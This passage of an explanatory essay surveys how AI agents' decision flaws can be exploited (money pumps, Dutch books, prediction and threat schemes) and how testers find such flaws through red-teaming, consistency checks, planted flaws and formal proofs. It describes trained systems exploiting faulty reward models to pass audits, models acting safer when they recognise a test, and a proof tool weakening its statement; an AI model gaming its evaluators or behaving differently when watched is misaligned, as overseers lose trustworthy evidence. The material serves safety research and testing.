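The coffee sellers that Huang and colleagues tested lost money when a buyer found, by chance, a story they couldn't handle. If an agent has a flaw in how it ranks options, estimates probabilities or makes decisions, an attacker may be able to work out an exploit on paper. Philosophers and economists have studied such flaws for about a century, mainly to settle what counts as rational. They have proved some results and still argue about others, and researchers have tested only a few on AI models.

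### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose you like sweet coffee but want to eat less sugar. You can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two lumps and three, so you prefer the smaller number each time. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, so you prefer three. Johan Gustafsson gives this example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

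Such preferences make possible a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. If the agent will pay $1 to swap its cup for one it prefers, it pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It then has its original cup and $3 less, and after a hundred rounds it has lost $300. But it loses nothing until somebody offers those swaps in that order, and an ordinary café has no reason to do so.

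An agent that knows all three offers in advance can protect itself by reasoning backwards. It would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A after paying $3. It would rather stop at C, so it makes the first swap, paying $1 for a cup it likes better, and refuses the second.

Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. The exploiter first asks for $1 to go away and leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the game. At the last offer the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. So at the second offer it is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, then, it is choosing between B and A minus $1. It prefers A to B by more than $1, so it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it foresaw that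 it wouldn't. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* presents another pump that foresight can't stop, provided that the exploiter is persistent.

A resolute agent would decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. Gustafsson objects that by the last offer the agent prefers C, so refusing would go against its own preference. If it changes its preferences to avoid this, it gives up its circular preferences, as the money-pump argument concludes it should. This objection may settle whether circular preferences are rational, but a resolute agent would still keep its money. A designer could forbid an agent to pay for anything it had previously owned, which would stop the money pump whether or not following the rule was rational. The rule works only if the agent remembers what it has owned, and an attacker who opened a new session for each trade might hide from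 the agent that it had once owned A.

Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational. A security engineer can't assume the agent will know this much, since attackers often know things their victims don't. An agent could therefore meet every requirement of rationality in Gustafsson's book and still be easy to exploit.

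Language models seem to have few circular preferences, at least about investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and risk, answering with a single letter and without reasoning first. On a scale where 1 means no circular preferences, eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1. The paper's table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857, though the text gives 0.957 as the lowest score.

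The models were less consistent when the set of options changed. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse should not affect the choice between the original two, but it shifted the odds in every model. An exploiter could try to charge an agent to swap portfolio B for A while such a decoy is available, then remove the decoy and charge it to swap back. This would rarely earn much. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that mostly the strength of their preferences changed, so the choice would flip only when the agent was nearly indifferent and therefore unwilling to pay much to swap.

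### Probabilities that don't add up

Inconsistent probabilities allow a similar exploit called a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a finite collection of events, someone can make a Dutch book against an agent if and only if the agent's probabilities are inconsistent.

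Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test fifteen models. They asked how likely a stock's return on the next day was to fall in various ranges, put each question in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000 and a small rise 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the event that one or the other would happen. A bettor who bought the two separate bets and sold the combined one, staking a third of a dollar on each, would make

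(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) ÷ 3 ≈ $0.011

whatever the stock did.

Across the fifteen models, the average profit a bettor could guarantee ranged from about 0.2% of the stake against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% against Mistral Small 3.2, almost 100 times as much. The models' accuracy differed much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More accurate models tended to be more consistent, but someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed how much more exploitable some models were than others.

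An attacker might also be able to widen the gaps. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their questions, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of these remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, and some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The errors were easy to reproduce, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking about all fourteen events at once nearly eliminated the inconsistency, but an attacker would ask about them separately.

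Even a tiny inconsistency can be expensive if the agent accepts bets of any size. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that multiplying every stake by the same number also multiplies the adversary's guaranteed payoff by that number. Limiting the stakes therefore limits the agent's loss.

Nobody placed real bets against these models, and a sensible agent wouldn't bet at exactly its own probabilities. If GPT-OSS-120B had charged a margin of one cent per dollar staked, an adversary's guaranteed profit would have disappeared in about 94 of the 100 cases that Andrews and Sarkar tested. Bookmakers charge such margins for other reasons, but the margins also give them this protection.

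### An offer that depends on a prediction

An agent with consistent preferences and probabilities may still lose to someone who can predict it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, imagine a seller with two boxes, each priced at $1. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and both of them know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. The box that the buyer takes contains money only if she was wrong, so her average gain is

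$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 a sale

It seems obvious that the buyer should keep the dollar. But *causal decision theory*, probably the most popular account of rational choice among philosophers, tells people to compare the effects of their actions and to treat whatever they can't affect as fixed. Nothing the buyer does today can change what is in the boxes. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at least one box contains $3. Whatever the buyer thinks she predicted, one of the boxes must therefore seem at least 50% likely to hold the money, and buying it looks worth at least

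0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The buyer expects to gain 50 cents or more but loses 25 cents on average. A seller would make about $250 from a thousand such buyers.

A worse predictor could do this too, as long as she beats random guessing, which is right half the time. If the seller is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. One of the boxes still looks worth at least 5 cents more than its price, and she makes $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 ≈ 5.5 cents a sale on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. An AI agent may be far more predictable, since anyone who has the code of a program that doesn't use randomness can predict its choice by running a copy.

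In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer. The buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so the buyer pays the 20 cents, even though refusing both offers would have cost nothing.

Defenders of causal decision theory have several answers. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the buyer should use the probabilities that hold at the moment of choice, not earlier ones. As the buyer leans towards one box, the money becomes more likely to be in the other, so the buyer leans back and remains undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer finds the money half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If the seller can foresee it, no choice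 is stable. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box would then be right, but he could understand someone who held that rationality neither requires nor forbids anything in such a case.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a coin toss protects only buyers who use one, and that a seller who saw the buyer toss a coin could empty both boxes. They are more hopeful about a buyer that considers several sets of probabilities and judges each box by the set least favorable to it. Such a buyer would decline both boxes, because each might well be empty.

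An older defence of causal reasoning comes from *Newcomb's problem*. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. As Schwarz puts the causal view, taking both is rational because it brings $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, even though most people who do so leave poorer than those who irrationally take one. On this view, the set-up rewards irrationality, so leaving poorer doesn't show that taking both was a mistake. This defence doesn't work as well for the two boxes at $1 each, because the buyer there could have walked away.

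The dispute is over whether causal decision theory recommends accepting the offer, not over the offer's arithmetic. There seems to be little evidence on whether AI agents would accept such an offer. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes Newcomb-like questions, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself. But a model's answers to these questions may not match what it would do with its owner's money.

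### Policies that invite threats

Someone may threaten to do $50,000 worth of damage unless an agent pays $10,000. Paying looks like the cheaper choice, and a policy of always making the cheaper choice costs nothing as long as nobody makes threats. Suppose that carrying out the threat would cost the threatener $1,000 and bring no benefit. If the agent gives in with probability p, the threatener can expect to gain

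p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

This is positive if p is more than one in eleven, or about 9%. Anyone who can predict an agent's response therefore has a reason to threaten one that always pays, but not one that reliably refuses. The two agents' accounts would look the same until the first threat.

Refusing also has risks. A threatener may misjudge the agent, or may have made a commitment it can't withdraw, and then the agent that refuses loses $50,000. Two agents that have both committed never to back down can do each other great harm.

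An exploiter may not need to make a threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an AI agent that trades shares and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The agent follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what the agent would expect to be true if it learned that it had taken that action. A researcher who is known to be honest has the agent's source code and can predict what it will do. He sends it a message only if there is no scandal and it will pay him, or if there is a scandal and it won't. Once the agent receives the message, it would therefore treat paying him as evidence that there is no scandal.

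Suppose he asks for $100 million. When the message arrives, the agent reasons that if it pays, there must be no scandal, so it will lose $100 million instead of $150 million. It pays, although paying can't prevent a scandal. An agent that the researcher expects to pay will lose on average

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

If the predictor expects an agent to refuse, he contacts it only when there is a scandal anyway, and the agent's average loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. So designers can't protect an agent from every predictor just by replacing causal reasoning with evidential reasoning.

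One proposed defence against threats is a *surrogate goal*. Designers give an agent an extra goal that doesn't matter to anyone, and have it respond to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its real goals. If threateners aim at the surrogate and carry out their threats, nobody gets hurt. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) sets up tests of this idea in scenarios such as online fraud and trade wars, with real, surrogate and pointless threats. The pointless threats matter because an agent that learned to give in to them too would have a new flaw.

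### Could a superintelligence keep such a flaw?

Stephen Casper's *Achilles heel hypothesis* (2020) is that even a superintelligent AI could have stable delusions about how to make decisions that lead it to act irrationally in adversarial settings. Under this hypothesis, high capability doesn't guarantee that an AI will notice and correct its own errors. Casper looked for candidates among the well-known paradoxes of decision theory and also considered how people might deliberately implant such weaknesses.

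An error can persist if the agent checks itself with the same faulty reasoning. Before the predictor examines it, a causal reasoner that expects to face Newcomb's problem would pay to commit itself to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the prediction. Once the prediction exists, the reasoner sees no reason to commit. So an AI that reviewed its own decision-making by causal standards would probably correct the error for future predictions but not for those already made.

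The same limit applies to the Monday offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't bind itself in advance. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not pay the 20 cents. But it might still bind itself to buying a box, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that any real system fits it. KataGo is perhaps the nearest example, because it was highly skilled yet had a persistent error, but it couldn't examine its own reasoning. An AI that could read about cyclic attacks and experiment on copies of itself would have a better chance of finding the error.

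### Manipulated beliefs and dangerous thoughts

Even an ideal reasoner might have such a weakness. The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is a mathematical model of perfect prediction that no computer could carry out in full. It includes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each n-bit program a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more.

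Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that outsiders could manipulate the universal prior. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If these beings realized that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they could produce a sequence that matched that person's observations up to a chosen moment and then diverged in whatever way suited them. Suppose the shortest unmanipulated explanation of the observations takes 1,000 bits and the shortest manipulated one takes 990. Both fit the past observations perfectly, but the manipulated explanation has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight, so the predictor would adopt its predictions.

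Solomonoff proved that if an n-bit program describes the real process, this kind of prediction has an expected total squared error of at most about 0.35 × n over an endless series of yes-or-no predictions. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 350, which is negligible over billions of predictions. But the theorem doesn't identify which predictions will be wrong, and a manipulator would concentrate its errors on the ones that matter.

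Christiano's conclusion depends on guesses about which universes have short programs and what their inhabitants would do. Training a neural network doesn't involve weighing every possible program, so the argument applies to current models at best by analogy.

A thought experiment from 2026 concerns how an AI chooses what to think about. An agent can't consider every consequence of an action. It also can't always plan which ones to consider, because that planning would itself need a plan, and so on without end. At some point it needs a rule of thumb, such as thinking about whatever is most likely to change its decision.

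Suppose an AI called Coral uses this rule, and a hostile AI has discovered a flaw in Coral's hardware. If Coral works out whether a certain statement is true, the computation will flip bits in its memory, as in a Rowhammer attack, and replace its goals with those of the hostile AI. The hostile AI therefore adopts a policy of cooperating with Coral only if the statement is true. This makes the statement relevant to Coral's decision, so Coral works out whether it is true, and the computation replaces Coral's goals.

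Coral could avoid this by first asking whether the thought was dangerous. Systems that ask too seldom are at risk, since one such thought could be enough. The story depends on a very unusual hardware flaw and an attacker, real or imagined, who knows exactly how to trigger it. Users have found a milder problem in practice. Asking a language model to describe the structure of its hidden reasoning can lead it to write the marker that ends that reasoning, so text meant to stay hidden appears in its answer.

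### When the judge is weaker than the system it judges

Most of these errors cost the agent itself money. Two further arguments describe how exploitable reasoning could lead to a catastrophe for people.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, starts from the fact that developers often use one model to train or check another. In a common method, people rate some of the main model's answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, is trained to predict their ratings. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, the main model will learn to give them, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone.

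Developers have seen AI systems exploit errors in how they are scored, on a small scale. Reward models give high scores to some kinds of gibberish, so developers usually penalize the system being trained for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Human judges can be fooled too. In one experiment, a robot trained on people's ratings learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

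FAR.AI's researchers judged how risky the main uses of a helper are, based on whether the main system could exploit it and whether anything would push the system to do so:

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring answers during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helping people judge difficult answers, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
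| Providing behaviour for the main system to copy | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Answering harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing looks fairly safe because the main system isn't trained to pass the audit. But a company that has spent a fortune on a model will probably adjust its training and try again if it fails. If a bad model had a 5% chance of passing each audit, and the chances were independent, the probability that one of twenty versions would pass is

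1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

As long as people can recognize bad behaviour, they can correct the helper system that evaluates the main system. A catastrophe becomes possible when the main system's work is too difficult for people to judge. The helper's errors then shape what the main system learns, and a main system with harmful goals could pass every check before it gained access to something important. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests limiting what the main system can learn about the helper, and calls for alignment methods that still work when the helper is faulty.

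In 2023, researchers estimated a 20% chance that this kind of vulnerability would be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They counted it as solved if nobody could practically cause a catastrophe by exploiting an AI, so a system that attackers could always trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still qualify. The percentages were personal judgements.

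### When the attacker changes what people want

An AI that serves its users faithfully can still do great harm if something corrupts what they want. Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human values probably have weaknesses like those of image classifiers. People's judgement works fairly well in familiar situations and may be close to random in others. An AI that sincerely tried to find what its users wanted most could come across a new addiction or a persuasive but mistaken moral argument. It could also give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up. The AI would then carry out their changed wishes, because it was designed to do what its users want.

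Dai's second worry is that people will use their own AIs to deliberately change other people's values. The attacker has an easier task than the defender because it's easy to measure whether the target has adopted the new belief. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. It could block all outside contact, but that would also cut its user off from good arguments. People with simple goals might have a further advantage over people who are still unsure what they value.

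One could reply that people, unlike image classifiers, can check their first reactions by careful reasoning, and that this has worked in a world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that the check helps, but thinks intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction, as they seem to in cults. Many people would object to having their values changed by a trick, even if they expected to be content afterwards, so they already distinguish good ways of changing their minds from bad ones. This is a reason to doubt the claim that values can't be mistaken because there is nothing else to measure them against.

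Perhaps an AI could follow what its users would want under safe conditions instead of what they say they want now. That would reduce the attacker's influence, but someone would have to decide which conditions are safe, and the AI would have to disregard some of its users' actual requests. People often manipulate each other already, but Dai's further claim that AI would make attack much easier than defence is a forecast.

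### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky considers questions about exploitable AI largely irrelevant to aligning a very advanced one. He agrees that any behaviour the builders don't understand is a bug and may lead to an exploit, just as the developers of the operating system OpenBSD treat every crash as a security problem. He thinks the remedy is to build stable, predictable systems, and that builders who find themselves working in an adversarial environment failed long before that point.

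This argument is persuasive when applied to an AI that is already searching for a way past its overseers. Removing flaws one at a time would be a poor defence against such a system, and it would be better never to build it.

The objection is weaker against FAR.AI's argument, because the adversary there can be a fairly stupid training process. Developers create this adversarial pressure on the first day of training, long before anyone has lost anything. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his dialogue on security mindset, that systematic selection for unusual outcomes matters more than whether an opponent is behind it.

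Dai could reply that an AI's builders don't choose who else builds one. Even if they made a predictable system that does what its users want, those users would still live among other people's AIs. Casper's proposal is for the situation that Yudkowsky regards as hopeless. An implanted weakness would be useful only if an AI had become an opponent and hadn't already found the weakness.

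## How can such errors be found before a capable attacker exists?

Builders need a way to test a system against attackers who don't exist yet, whether they aim for a predictable system from the start, as Yudkowsky advises, or remove flaws one at a time. Testers as capable as those attackers could just attack the system. Testers are usually less capable, so they give themselves advantages that most real attackers won't have.

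### Substitutes for a stronger attacker

Testers commonly have the advantage of greater access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see everything inside a model, attackers who can see the probability it assigns to each possible output, and attackers who can see only its output text. A tester who can see inside the model can stand in for a future attacker who has stolen the weights, or one who can work out what the model reacts to from its answers alone.

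Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that access to a model's internals can make such errors much easier to find. They took a program that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation, and reworded one fact in each case without changing its meaning. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but when they used the program's internals to choose the fact it relied on most, rewording that fact flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

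Access to a model's weights helps less with language models, because gradient-based attacks are still unreliable on text. It also doesn't help a tester come up with ideas for attacks, so someone who could read every weight in the coffee-selling agents might never think of inventing a coffee treaty.

Testers can make up for having less skill than a future attacker by making many more attempts. Suppose each message from the attacker has a 10% chance of fooling an agent, and each message from a tester has a 0.1% chance. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs 29 messages and the tester needs about 3,000, which a program can send overnight. But more attempts don't help if the tester never writes the kind of message that works. Human testers mostly try attacks they can imagine, which is why Huang and colleagues generated theirs from Wikipedia articles.

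Testers can use extra computing power to simulate future attackers, who will be able to run the same search more cheaply. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day, since breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can manage. But extra computing power doesn't simulate an attacker who has thought of a better method.

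Testers can also attack a copy of the target that never changes. This imitates an attacker who learns faster than the owner can respond. It exaggerates the danger from slow or clumsy attackers, whom a real owner might notice and block. The results apply only to that copy, so the owner has to test again after an update.

An attacker trained against one target, like the adversary that beat KataGo, is probably the closest imitation of a strong opponent. It can be bad at everything else, so people can build one long before they can build a generally capable attacker. But the training needs a clear score and many attempts. Go provides both, whereas an attempt to win an agent's trust over several weeks is much harder to score. Training also tends to settle on the first trick that works, as the KataGo adversary did until the researchers blocked that trick.

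### Checks that need no right answer

Testers can find some errors without being clever attackers or even knowing the right answer, by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

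A tester can look for such errors with what Fluri and colleagues call a *consistency check*. The tester picks questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, and looks for cases where the model's answers aren't. They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In about 180 of 200,000 such positions, its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5.

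A directed search found more of these serious errors. With a stronger setting of Leela, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while a program that kept varying the most promising positions found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then gave Black no chance once the move was played. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven.

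Probabilities allow similar checks. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that more than half of US senators will be women in 2035, and in another session gives a 50% chance that half or fewer will be. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. A bettor could sell the model tickets on the two outcomes for 60 and 50 cents, with the winning ticket paying $1, and make ten cents either way.

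*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, in which the model's prices move as the bettor trades, so that the profit runs out. If the model gives an event the probability a and its opposite the probability b, the most that the bettor can guarantee, in dollars, works out at

−2 × ln(√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b))

For 60% and 50%, the profit is about one cent. A model fails a check if the profit is at least $0.01, so this pair only just fails. The measure penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Probabilities of 1% and 95% add up to four points less than 100% and yield about 1.6 cents, ten times as much as 52% and 52%, which add up to four points more than 100%. That seems reasonable, since 1% and 5% imply very different bets.

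Correcting one inconsistency may not correct others. In 2023 GPT-4 was off by more than 20 points on 10.9% of such pairs of opposite questions. When Fluri and colleagues told it to write out the opposite question first and then answer both, this fell to 2.9%. But large differences between its answers to reworded questions became more common, rising from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on a more complicated check involving conditional probabilities. A model trained to pass a published list of checks could therefore still fail checks that aren't on the list.

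Newer models still have inconsistencies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the *law of total probability*. If a parcel has a 10% chance of being late in good weather and a 50% chance in snow, and snow is 20% likely, then the overall chance of a late parcel must be

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

The least consistent model was about 4.5 times as inconsistent as the best. The persistent errors were specific to particular questions and unrelated to how long the models reasoned, so more thinking time seems unlikely to remove them. They also tended to occur where the models' answers were wrong, so testers can use them to choose which answers to examine. Andrews and Sarkar found more inconsistency when the logical relations between the events they asked about were more complicated.

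An attacker can ask related questions in separate sessions, so testers should too, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* does in one of its two set-ups.

A model can pass every check of this kind and still be easy to cheat. The shop's agent, for example, consistently believed every discount claim. To catch this flaw, the owners would have needed a rule such as "a customer's unsupported claim must not change what the order costs", and if they had thought of that rule, they would probably have fixed the agent already.

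An AI tester can propose some of the rules that a program should follow. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent read a program's documentation, infer what should always be true of its results, and search for exceptions. It found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers when only positive ones were possible. Of 50 reports that people reviewed, 56% described real bugs. The agent also reported that a function put Easter on days other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the function was using an older calendar.

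### Planted flaws

A red team that reports 30 flaws may have found nearly all of them or hardly any. One way to tell is to plant some flaws without telling the team and see how many it finds. If the owners plant 20 in a copy of the system and the team finds 15, it has found 75% of the planted flaws. If it found the same share of the real ones, there were

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

real flaws, and ten remain. With only 20 planted flaws, though, the team's true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which would put the total between 33 and 59. Even a team that found all 20 might be missing up to 14% of flaws like them.

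A team that finds the planted flaws may still miss real ones, because the owners can plant only flaws they can think of, and those may be easier to find. The owners can imitate the style of real mistakes in software, but a realistic flaw may be harder to plant in a language model. They might train a copy of the model to believe anyone who cites a regulation, yet a weakness made in an afternoon of extra training may be cruder than one that arose during months of ordinary training.

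Researchers can test search methods on real past flaws instead of invented ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) used past flaws to compare four ways of searching for *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automatic tools detect. The simplest of the four methods worked best. But somebody had already managed to find these past flaws, so a method that finds 90% of them might do much worse on flaws that nobody has found. A model's training data may also have included descriptions of the old bugs.

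### What two teams have in common

The overlap between two red teams' findings can also show roughly how many flaws remain, as it did for the two AI searches of open-source software. If the teams work separately and find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58, so an estimated 42 remain. The overlap could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, and the estimated total would then have been 150 or 75.

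A bigger problem is that both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. Imagine a system with 200 flaws, 40 of them easy and 160 hard. Each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 24 + 16 = 40 flaws. On average, the flaws that both find number

40 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 160 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 16

and so the estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 16 = 100, half the true number. The teams would believe they had found nearly two thirds of the flaws when they had found less than a third. If there were another 1,000 flaws that neither team could find at all, the estimate would still be 100.

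To reduce shared blind spots, it seems better to combine people and several models, or to give one team access to the system's internals and the other only a chat window. But if the teams deliberately search different parts of the system, they will find few of the same flaws for that reason alone, and the estimate will be too high.

It isn't clear how to count flaws in AI models. A person would call all the rings of stones that beat the Go program KataGo one flaw, but KataGo had to learn to handle them more or less separately. If two teams find rings of different sizes, their findings overlap by one flaw if all rings count as the same flaw, and by none if each size counts separately.

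### Proof instead of search

A mathematical proof can rule out a flaw without anyone having to imagine the attack. Until recently, such proofs took experts years even for small programs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with a company called Theorem.

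The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. The team restated the goal of each test as a mathematical claim that the compiled program will finish normally on any input, and Claude wrote the proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and every input under 64 megabytes. That is more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, far too many to test one by one.

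OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because a proof-checking program called Rocq verifies every step. While trying to prove that the libraries had no such bugs, Claude found and repaired hundreds that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory, the same kind of flaw that the Morris worm exploited in the finger program.

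The guarantee applies to a model of the computer in which the program runs one task at a time on a RISC-V processor and the hardware never malfunctions, so it does not cover a Rowhammer attack. It also covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use.

The software that runs or checks a proved program can also have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, another proof language, and finding a memory overflow in the code that Lean programs run on. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, a 2026 project, tried to reduce this risk by verifying a small operating system, xv6, down to the bytes of its compiled code. This took about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of program, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line. The project found 11 bugs in xv6,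 but also one in the processor description that the proofs relied on.

A proof can also be correct and prove the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) retell a case in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean. The step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 5 × 9 = 45). The tool added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement had a valid proof even though the original step was false. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken what it has to prove.

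### Why nobody can prove good judgement

"The program doesn't crash" is a precise statement about every possible input, but nobody has an equally precise version of "the agent reasons well when someone tries to manipulate it". For example, the message "You promised me ninety percent off" reads the same whether it is true or false, so no rule based on the text alone can determine when the agent should believe it.

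Ordinary code could make the till reject any discount that isn't in the shop's records, and someone could prove that the code does this. But owners use an AI agent mostly for cases that such rules don't settle, like whether an unusual complaint deserves a refund.

Even in software, writing the specification can be most of the work. Python, one of the most popular programming languages, has no precise written definition. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents write one by copying the standard Python program into Lean, function by function, and comparing each copy with the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The agents had a working Python to compare with, but no existing agent or person resists manipulation well enough for a specification to simply copy them.

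The size of neural networks is another difficulty. Fluri and colleagues note that verifying that small changes to an input can't fool a network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A precise definition of manipulation would therefore not immediately lead to a proof about a large language model.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it recognises 80% of the testers' attacks as tests and resists all of those, but falls for 5% of the rest. The testers will measure a success rate of 1%, but a criminal whose messages look like everyday business will succeed 5% of the time. Testing would still reveal a flaw like the shop agent's, because that agent behaved the same way with everyone.

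Recognising a test can also make a model's results look worse. An agent that realises the coffee beans are imaginary may go along with a coffee treaty that it would reject in a real shop. Testers can reduce errors in both directions by using realistic tasks, with the clutter and spelling mistakes of real correspondence. They can also compare the cases where the model mentions a test with those where it doesn't, though a model may notice a test without mentioning it. None of the usual substitutes for a strong attacker solves this problem, and sending thousands of similar attacks may make the test easier to recognise.

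### Whether to publish an attack

When testers find an attack that works, other owners need to know about it, but criminals could use the same information. The established compromise for ordinary software is for the finder to tell the maintainers privately and publish once a repair is available. Maaz and colleagues had people check each bug before reporting it, to avoid wasting the maintainers' time.

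Reporting flaws to developers so they can fix them works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. An attack on one model often works on others, so whoever finds it may have to warn dozens of companies, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Retraining a model may take longer than correcting a line of code, and it may not remove the flaw. Published attacks also become much less useful as tests, since developers can train later models to resist those exact messages.

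Keeping attacks secret also makes test results harder to check. Many defences against adversarial examples looked sound until outsiders could study them, and if a company publishes only its success rates, everyone else has to trust its testers. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the method and the results, and give the working messages only to people who are repairing or checking the affected systems.

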